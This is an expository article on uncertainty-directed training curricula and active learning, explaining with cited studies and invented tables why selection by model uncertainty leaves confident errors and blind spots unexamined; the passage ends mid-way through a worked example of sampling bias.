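# Uncertainty-directed curricula and the errors they leave unexamined

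## What an uncertainty-directed curriculum is and why it might miss errors

An uncertainty-directed curriculum is a training procedure that chooses the next examples, environments or problems by how uncertain the current model is about them. In classification, this is called active learning. Settles (2009) explains the rationale in *Active Learning Literature Survey*: a learning algorithm can reach greater accuracy with fewer labelled examples if it can choose the data it learns from. However, a model can be wrong about an input without showing any uncertainty, and a procedure that selects uncertain inputs will miss that error.

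### The loop

The procedure starts with a model that has had a little training and with a pool, the set of unlabelled or untried inputs the curriculum picks from. It then repeats four steps.

1. Run the current model on the pool and compute an uncertainty signal for each input, a number that ranks inputs by how unsure the model is.
2. Apply a selection rule, which turns that number into a choice of what to train on next. The simplest rule takes the highest scores.
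3. Get labels for the chosen inputs from a person, or rewards from a simulator or an automatic checker.
4. Train again on everything collected so far, and return to the first step.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave this loop the name "uncertainty sampling" and tried it on news headlines. Their classifier estimated the probability that a headline belonged to a given topic, such as bonds or hostages, and each round picked four headlines with probabilities close to one half, two above and two below. A run began with three positive examples and went through 249 rounds, which makes 999 labels out of a training set of 319,463. For most topics random sampling needed 100,000 labels or more to do as well, and in some cases the ratio reached 500 to one. The topics were rare, which explains much of the gap: if one text in a thousand belongs to a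 class, 500 random texts will usually contain no member of it, and the classifier has nothing to learn from. (On six of the ten topics the 999 chosen headlines even beat the full training set. Lewis and Gale read this as a flaw in how their classifier used large training sets, and they were probably right.)

Labels cost money because people have to make them. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives the example of speech recognition, where recordings are cheap but someone must mark by hand where each speech sound begins and ends. He also calculates how large the saving can be in the most favorable case, where a single cut-off on a line separates two classes. A learner can then search for the cut-off by repeatedly halving the interval, and about 20 labels achieve what would take a million random ones.

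The loop is still used for labelling. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) adapted language models at Google Ads to spot problem ads such as clickbait. Experts labelled only pairs of very similar ads to which the model had given different labels. Fewer than 500 such examples replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the larger of two models' agreement with the experts rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The smaller model's agreement hardly changed. Only the small set had expert labels, so some of the gain may come from the experts' labelling rather than the selection of examples.

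In robotics, the pool consists of simulated worlds. Domain randomization trains a robot in many such worlds, with varied physics or appearance, so that what it learns carries over to the real one. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), an automatic version widens the range of each varied quantity once the policy (the robot's learned rule for choosing actions) performs well enough within the current range, which turns randomization into a curriculum. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes a more targeted search, in which a second learned policy looks for worlds where the robot behaves differently than it does in a reference world. Both methods measure uncertainty only indirectly, the first through performance and the second through changes in behaviour.

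Developers of language models use the loop in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The model usually answers each problem several times, and these answers, called a rollout group, are scored against each other. If every answer gets the same reward, the group is a zero-variance group and the model learns nothing from it. After each pass through the data, the training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) therefore removes the problems that the model solved every time or never, then puts unsolved ones back with a probability of 10%. *DARE* (2026) more often draws problems with an estimated success rate near one half, where rewards vary most. It uses this rate to select problems much as Lewis and Gale used a probability near one half to select headlines.

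### Confidence, calibration and doubt

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. Engineers can read it from the model's output probabilities or ask the model to state it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so a calibrated model is right on nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. In a chart-reading quiz from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), two models differed in accuracy but could not be told apart by their stated confidence. Over 102 scored answers each, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time.

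Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-choice questions and computed each model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The most accurate model did not have the best score, though the top two scores are the same to three decimal places.

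An uncertainty-directed curriculum depends more on the order of a model's confidences than on their size. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of resolving each one. On the 87 that proved to be clear and still open, its forecasts were very badly calibrated, averaging 61.7% against a success rate of 10.3%. Yet a conjecture it resolved had a higher forecast than one it did not resolve about 71% of the time. A rule that picks the items with the lowest forecasts would choose the same items if every forecast were divided by six, but it would miss errors among the items with the highest forecasts. The model made some errors there, resolving three of the nine conjectures it had given forecasts of 80% or more.

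A blind spot is a region of inputs where the model is wrong but its uncertainty signal is low. Older papers call such inputs "unknown unknowns" and use "known unknowns" for those on which a model errs with low confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn only colour and label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

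Uncertainty can be epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it, or aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise that no amount of data would remove. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if a curriculum ranks inputs by the total of the two, a high score may come entirely from noise, in which case labeling those inputs is wasted effort. Which kind of uncertainty an input has also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that describing the same inputs by more features can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, though the model then needs more data to fit.

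*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) adds a case that fits neither category. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B. Each A label is a separate coin flip, while all B labels equal the result of one hidden coin flip made at the start. If all the training data come from A, a million more A examples leave the uncertainty about B at one bit, but a single B label removes it. Whether more data would remove an uncertainty therefore depends on where the data come from, which the curriculum decides.

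### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on such a curriculum alone runs as follows.

1. Some errors are held with confidence.
2. The selection rule rarely picks confident inputs.
3. Training on other inputs does not repair those errors.
4. Checks run on the selected data do not show them.

If the first three hold, the errors survive training. The fourth adds that nobody notices them. It deserves separate treatment because a team that knows about a blind spot can label examples from it and train on them, regardless of the selection rule.

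A model would have no confident errors if the uncertainty signal ranked every error above every correct answer, or at least high enough for the budget to reach it. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 98% confidence can be expected to get 20 of them wrong. The method that produces the signal can also underestimate the true uncertainty, a problem Lewis and Gale listed among the theoretical failings of their single-classifier method.

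An uncertainty-directed curriculum seems almost by definition to skip inputs the model is confident about, but some selection rules still include them. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives an example of skipping: if the model is unsure whether a photo shows a cat, a person is asked, and if it is sure, nobody is. A designer can instead add a selection floor, a minimum probability of being picked that every input keeps however confident the model is about it. *DARE* still samples easy and hard problems, but with lower probability. Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, pair each query aimed at a doubtful region with one drawn at random from all the data, because a label that looks settled for a neighbourhood can be wrong in a smaller part of it. Even without a floor, retraining may make the model unsure about an input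 it used to be sure about, and the next round will then select that input. Lewis and Gale similarly saw their process as an exploration in which the defects of one round's classifier lead to compensating examples later.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which is the hardest to judge by reasoning alone. It would be false if training on the uncertain inputs also helped correct the confident errors. In the white dogs example, suppose the pool also holds grey dogs and grey cats, and a classifier that goes by colour is unsure about them. Because colour does not separate the grey animals, training on their labels would push the classifier towards using ears and noses, and perhaps correct its errors on white dogs without anyone having labelled one. Young's coins are the opposite extreme, where examples of one kind carry no information about the other. Real data presumably lie somewhere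 in between, and experiments are needed to find out where.

The premise about checks fails if someone runs a random audit, which draws inputs without regard to the model's uncertainty, and the audit is large enough to catch a rare error. It may also fail if an analyst can correct the selected sample for the way it was chosen. Lewis and Gale left this problem open in 1994, saying that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from a non-random sample would need new methods. Reusing the selected data is tempting because the labels are already paid for. Krause and Chang split their expert labels at random into training and evaluation sets, so both sets come from the same confusing pairs of ads. That is a sound test of whether the model has improved on confusing ads, but it doesn't test the ads that the model accepts with confidence. Such a check can even look very productive, since an inspector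 who samples only low-confidence cases will find the largest number of errors, but Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) observe in *Beat the Machine* that all of these errors will be known unknowns.

### An invented example

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 inputs. The model is confidently right on 8,800 of them and confidently wrong on 200. It is unsure about the remaining 1,000 and gets 400 of those wrong. The team has a budget for 1,000 labels and spends it all on the unsure inputs. After retraining, the model makes 50 errors on those inputs, and its answers on the rest of the pool have not changed.

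| Inputs (invented) | Number | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 8,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure | 1,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Confident and wrong | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 250 (2.5%) |

Total error has fallen from 6% to 2.5%, so the method works. Random labelling would probably have done worse, since 1,000 random inputs would have contained 60 errors on average, against the 400 that the curriculum found. But 20 of those 60 would have been confident errors, and the curriculum found none of that kind. Confident errors made up a third of all errors before the extra training and make up four fifths of them now. Another round aimed at the inputs the model is still unsure about can remove at most 50 errors, unless what the model learns from them also corrects some of its confident errors.

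Suppose the team now tests the new model on fresh inputs of the kind it used to be unsure about. The error rate on these inputs has dropped from 40% to 5%. Because 5% is higher than the true rate of 2.5%, the team may well think its estimate is cautious, but the test cannot include any of the 200.

A calibration check would not have revealed the errors either. Both before and after the curriculum, the model is right on 8,800 of the 9,000 inputs in the two confident groups, or 97.8%. If it reported 97.8% confidence on each of them, it would be perfectly calibrated over those 9,000 inputs despite the 200 errors. These errors would pose a small and fairly even risk if they were scattered at random. But Lakkaraju and colleagues expect errors from biased training data to cluster, as the white dogs do, and the model would then fail on nearly every input of one kind.

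## Choosing an uncertainty signal and knowing what it cannot see

An uncertainty-directed curriculum can reach a cluster of errors such as the white dogs only if its uncertainty signal is high there. Engineers can take the signal from a single model's probabilities, from differences between several models, or, with a language model, from its stated confidence or how often it repeats an answer. Because the pool has no labels, these signals measure how models behave on an input without comparing their output to the right answer, so each can be low on an input that the model gets wrong.

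### Signals from one model's probabilities

A classifier gives every class a probability. Write p1 for the largest of these, p2 for the second largest, and so on.

- Least confidence is 1 − p1, the probability the model gives to everything except its own answer.
- Margin is p1 − p2. A small margin means doubt, so the selection rule takes the inputs with the smallest values.
- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all classes and measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable.

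With two classes, these signals always put inputs in the same order. With three or more, they can disagree.

| Input (invented) | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.44 |
| C | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

A rule that uses least confidence or margin picks A first, and a rule that uses entropy picks B. Every rule picks C last, whether the model's answer to C is right or wrong. When p1 is close to 1, little probability remains for the other classes, so all three signals must indicate certainty. The choice of signal affects which doubtful inputs get labels first, but it doesn't help find the model's confident errors. *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (Kottke, Herde and colleagues, 2020) says that uncertainty sampling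 works near the boundary between classes and does not search for large regions that the classifier gets wrong.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes highly confident about inputs far from its training data. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between two class scores grows in proportion to the distance, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, pushes the probability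 of the leading class towards 1. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, a two-class network is 73% confident at distance 2, 99.3% confident at distance 10 and 99.995% confident at distance 20.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical linear weights in a region, which hardly ever happens in a trained network. Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration that divides all the scores by a constant, does not help, because the gap between scores still grows without limit. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, units respond to the distance from stored training points, and all classes become about equally probable far from those points.

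Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the others, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. To reduce overconfidence on images, Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, searched near each one for the point where the network was most confident, and trained the network to give equal probability to every class there. Confidence then also fell on images from unrelated datasets, and accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

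Later work found provable fixes. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the single set of weights, at least in the last layer, with a probability distribution over weights. This lowers confidence far from the data, but only to a limit, and lowering it further makes the network unsure near the data as well. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) explains this limit. Confidence depends on the ratio of the score to its standard deviation. The variance of the score grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the score, and the ratio levels off. The paper adds a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which makes the ratio fall to zero and the network maximally uncertain. Engineers can add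 this component to an already trained Bayesian network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the network an extra output class, whose probability comes to dominate as inputs move away from the data.

These repairs depend on distance, so they do not help with white dogs, which a classifier that uses only colour cannot tell from the white cats in its training data.

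### Several models and the errors they share

Another approach is to train several models and see where they differ. The usual version is a deep ensemble, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines as a set of models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities. A more refined one is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. It is high when each member is sure of its answer but the answers differ. Selecting inputs by it goes by the name BALD. (Theorists also use a stricter notion, the version space, which contains every classifier of a given type that fits the labels so far, and not only the few that someone has trained.)

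| Input (invented) | Four members' probability of "cat" | Variance | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessly blurred photo | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Grey animal | 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| White dog | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The blurred photo shows the advantage of variance and mutual information. Entropy ranks it as high as the grey animal, even though labelling it would not help, while the other two signals rank it at the bottom. But they also rank the white dog at the bottom, because all four members have learned the same wrong rule from the same pictures.

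*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that ensemble disagreement includes no comparison with the training inputs, so engineers have to test whether it rises on unfamiliar ones. It did not rise enough in the graph neural networks of *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), where the ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. The uncertainty from disagreement was well below the uncertainty from noise, whereas an earlier study of computer vision had found it about five times as large. Even when the inputs shifted and errors grew, the members kept agreeing. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that adding models can make this worse. When disagreement is measured between several ensembles, it vanishes as each ensemble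 gets larger.

Models from different developers should share fewer errors than models that differ only in their seeds, but they still share many. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities, which makes a committee of the best models less useful for exposing its members' mistakes.

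*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions. These correlations exaggerate how much the models share false beliefs, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Three forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

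### Missing features and wrong labels

Every member of an ensemble can also lack the same information. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in comments on German parties' TikTok videos. The classifiers had only the comment text, as did the people and language models that labelled it, although some comments can be fully understood only with the video. If the text alone strongly suggests the wrong reading, adding more models that use the same text will not produce disagreement. The same problem arises in robotics when a simulator lacks a feature of the real world.

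One comment combined a sarcastic emoji with a slogan about accepting people as they are and the word *Leitkultur*, a charged term for a dominant culture that newcomers are expected to adopt. The sarcasm could be aimed at either side. Classifiers trained on labels from people, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 all predicted the reading that human annotators had rejected, with confidences of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.92. The comment was one of a few that at least nine in ten training runs got wrong under all three sets of labels, so an ensemble of those runs would have shown almost no disagreement.

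Wrong labels can also produce confident errors if they are consistently wrong. Random labelling mistakes tend to lower a classifier's confidence, but a classifier can learn a systematic mistake like any other pattern. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 gave the label "hostile" 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Hakimi and colleagues then measured how many of each classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.90, across four types of classifier.

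| Source of the training labels | Number of labels | Share of errors above 0.90 confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | about 24,700 | 21–39% |

The rows differ in the amount of training data as well as the source of the labels. The classifiers trained on language-model labels had over six times as much data, which could by itself have made them more confident. The test also counts the majority view of human annotators as correct, but annotators agreed only moderately on this task, so some of the counted errors are cases that annotators disputed. Still, the GPT-5.2 classifiers were more accurate than the human-trained ones for three of the four types, and a reviewer who checked only the cases a classifier was unsure about would miss a larger share of their errors.

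### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so engineers often ask it to state a confidence c. The uncertainty signal is then 1 − c, so a stated confidence of 95% gives 0.05. For a numerical prediction, the model can state a standard deviation instead.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, tested how well models' stated uncertainty ranks their errors, which is what a curriculum needs it to do. Seven frontier models, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, predicted properties of molecules after seeing between 30 and about 1,000 examples in the prompt. On the three datasets that the models had not memorised, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means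 the same order. Each test used 150 molecules, so each correlation is uncertain by about 0.15 either way. As a rough guide, if the two quantities were related as in a bivariate normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.3, about 28% of the largest tenth of errors would fall in the half of the predictions that the model is surer of, compared with 50% if there were no relation.

So the signal is useful but misses some errors. Classical methods trained on the same molecules ranked their own errors about equally well, which suggests that the task is hard rather than that language models are unusually bad at it. The spread of a model's answers over three calls ranked errors better than its stated uncertainty in only 8 of 126 combinations of dataset, model and number of examples, though three calls are very few for estimating a spread. Busch and colleagues did not run an active-learning loop,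 so we don't know how much data the signal would save.

Stated numbers are also coarse. The models in that study typically used about 30 different values for 150 molecules, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes stated confidence collapsing to a handful of values. Many inputs then tie at the budget cutoff. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model also states different confidences in samples that give the same answer, which adds noise.

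There is currently little reason to rely on small perturbations to find confident errors. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether confident errors are more fragile than confident correct answers and found no evidence that they are. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes/no questions of fact. It got 36.1% of the questions wrong, and on 21.1% of the questions it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so well over half of its errors were confident ones. Okutomi then ran 40 of the confidently wrong questions and 40 of the confidently right ones through three open-weight models, adding slight random noise to the internal representation of the text and measuring how far each model's final internal state moved. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average movement was 17.11 for the wrong group and 16.82 for the right group, a difference well within chance, and the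 other two models gave similar results. Rewording the questions did not separate the groups either. The test could have missed a real difference, because it was small and the errors were GPT-4.1-mini's, not those of the models whose internal states Okutomi measured.

Agreement among sampled answers can serve as an uncertainty signal without the model having to state a confidence number. An engineer asks the same question k times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group. If eight samples give "Paris" five times, "Lyon" twice and "Nice" once, agreement is 5/8, or 0.625. The entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy, is 1.30 bits. Eight identical answers give an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, even if the answer is wrong.

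Checking whether repeated samples agree works well when a model is guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. But Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all of 15 samples. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on repeated errors. That drop follows from the definition, because the samples agree completely on every repeated error. Signals that involve no sampling also did worse on repeated errors. The score for the answer's probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63,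 and the score for a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. An error that escapes one signal is thus more likely to escape the others too.

Repeated errors also persist as models get larger. In two model families from 2024, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of errors that varied between samples fell sharply with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly.

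A second model can help detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong and that offered three wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model to the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with both probes trained on a different set of questions, the AUROC for repeated errors rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

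Letting a model reason before it answers makes its errors rarer but more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights and sampled eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on made two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average, so the total number of errors hidden by agreement need not have grown. Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who reported that on graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong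 48% of the time. That figure comes from runs by students who did not record the exact model versions, and part of the agreement came from the model's preference for certain answer positions.

Models make some confident errors even when they have the right information. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers of this kind and found that between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and certainty measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of false answers with both high probability and low semantic entropy.

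### How post-training changes the signal

Post-training, which uses example answers and rewards to adjust a language model already trained to predict text, often makes the model's confidence less reliable. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question in more than 650 experiments. Models without post-training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. For example, when 70% of their samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferences between answers damaged it considerably.

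Nakkiran and colleagues trace this to the training objective. Text prediction penalises bad probabilities, so a model that is 70% confident where it is right 60% of the time could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence. Training should remove such a gap if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. Rewarding correct answers puts no comparable pressure on confidence. Step-by-step reasoning also disturbs calibration, because the model cannot predict its answer in advance, but this may leave it underconfident. On school mathematics, the majority answers of models without post-training were almost always right, even when the majority was slim. An uncertainty-directed curriculum would waste labels on such problems.

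Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed the change during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-8B. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Overconfidence, measured using only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from roughly 0.08 to 0.03. The narrower spread may matter more for a curriculum, because noise can easily change the order of the inputs when nearly all confidences lie within a few points of each other.

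Kalai and colleagues add a cause outside the training algorithm, which is how benchmarks are scored. Most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits doubt. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that training harms calibration because hardly anyone measures it. It also cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so the wording of the request affects the uncertainty signal.

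The damage is avoidable. Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128 and kept the accuracy gains of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports improvements in both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses agreement among answers as part of the reward.

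### Why good calibration does not rule out blind spots

Even if post-training can produce a well-calibrated model, that model can still have blind spots, because calibration is an average over all inputs with the same confidence. This is why the 200 confident errors in the earlier invented pool did not affect it. Calibration also stays the same however the errors are distributed among inputs with the same confidence.

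Suppose a model answers 10,000 inputs with 98% confidence and is right on 9,800 of them.

| Inputs (invented) | Answers at 98% confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| Everything else | 9,790 | 9,790 | 100% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The expected calibration error is exactly zero, yet the model is wrong on 95% of white dogs. Every input has the same confidence, so no confidence threshold can separate white dogs from the rest. Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of inputs. If white dogs made up a fifth of the inputs after release, accuracy would drop to 81% while confidence stayed at 98%. Measuring calibration separately for white dogs would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to think of grouping them.

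If a model is calibrated and the mix of inputs stays the same, at most 2% of the answers it gives at 98% confidence are wrong, which is good enough for some purposes. A curriculum makes it harder to assume that the mix stays the same, because it trains on a different mix from the one in the pool, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to arise only on data like the training data.

A model can be calibrated even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. A curriculum that used such a signal to choose examples would in effect pick at random, because every example would have the same score.

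### Choosing a signal and testing it

Cost and access often determine which uncertainty signal a team uses. Commercial services may not reveal a model's probabilities, and few teams can afford to train a large model five times.

| Signal | Cost per input | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | One run of the model | Directly estimates the chance of error |
| Margin | One run | Finds pairs of classes that the model confuses |
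| Entropy | One run | Takes all classes into account |
| Ensemble disagreement | One run of each member, after training them all | Can show where the training data leave the answer open |
| Mutual information | Same as ensemble disagreement | Gives low priority to inputs that are merely noisy |
| Stated confidence | One request | Needs no access to probabilities |
| Answer agreement | Several requests | Exposes guesses, and works with free text |

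*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives another reason to favour stated confidence for post-trained language models: it cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' own probabilities.

Whichever signal a team prefers, it can test it before spending the main labelling budget.

1. Draw inputs at random from the pool, label them and keep them out of training. If 2% of the pool consists of confident errors, 500 labels will contain about ten.
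2. Apply the planned selection rule to this sample and count the share of all errors that it would leave unpicked.
3. Read those errors and look for a common feature, since a cluster is more worrying than a scatter.
4. Check whether a second signal, preferably from a different model, would have picked them.

The count in step 2 is more useful than a general score such as AUROC. In the invented pool of 10,000 inputs from the previous section, a signal that only separates the 1,000 unsure inputs from the rest has a respectable AUROC of 0.80 but misses a third of the errors. Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, even though some of the signals had high AUROCs. Althoubi therefore recommends judging a signal by the decisions it improves. For a curriculum, this means training one model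 on the selected inputs and another on the same number of random ones, then comparing both on a random test set.

The test also needs repeating whenever the model changes. In Althoubi's experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off and more likely to be wrong when it was on. A team that tested the signal in one mode and then switched to the other would have used its labels on the answers most likely to be right.

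## Picking examples to label: how sampling bias arises and how much it costs

The first examples to be labelled are usually chosen at random, so they resemble the pool. A selection rule that favours inputs with uncertain predictions then makes the labelled set less typical of the pool with each round. Dasgupta considers this difference, called sampling bias, the most fundamental challenge of active learning. It can be harmless or even useful, because inputs near the boundary between two classes often improve a classifier the most. But it can also produce a worse classifier than random labelling would, however many labels are collected.

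### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta shows the harmful case with points on a line, in four groups that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. Every classifier is a threshold that labels inputs to its right + and inputs to its left −. The best threshold, w*, has an error of 2.5%. The learner ends up at w, with an error of 5%, because it wrongly assumes that all of group 2 is −. The labels below fit these facts.

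| Group | Share of data | Position (invented) | True labels | Errors of w (at 5) | Errors of w* (at 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0 to 1 | all − | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.2 to 1.4 | all + | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | 3.5 to 6.5 | − below 5, + above | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | 9 to 10 | all + | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 5% | 2.5% |

No threshold classifies every input correctly, because the + inputs of group 2 lie to the left of the − inputs of group 3. The best threshold misclassifies the left half of group 3, which is only 2.5% of the data.

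Suppose the learner sets its threshold midway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive example labelled so far, then queries the label of the unlabelled input nearest to that threshold.

1. The starting sample may well come entirely from groups 1 and 4, which hold 90% of the data. If its highest − is at 0.8 and its lowest + at 9.4, the threshold goes to 5.1.
2. The nearest input is in group 3, at about 5.1, and its label is +.
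3. The threshold moves to 2.95, halfway between 0.8 and 5.1. The nearest input is now the left edge of group 3, at 3.5, since group 2 ends at 1.4. Its label is −.
4. The closest − and the closest + are now both in group 3, so the next threshold lies between them, and so does every later query. The threshold goes to 4.3, 4.7 and 4.9 and settles at 5.

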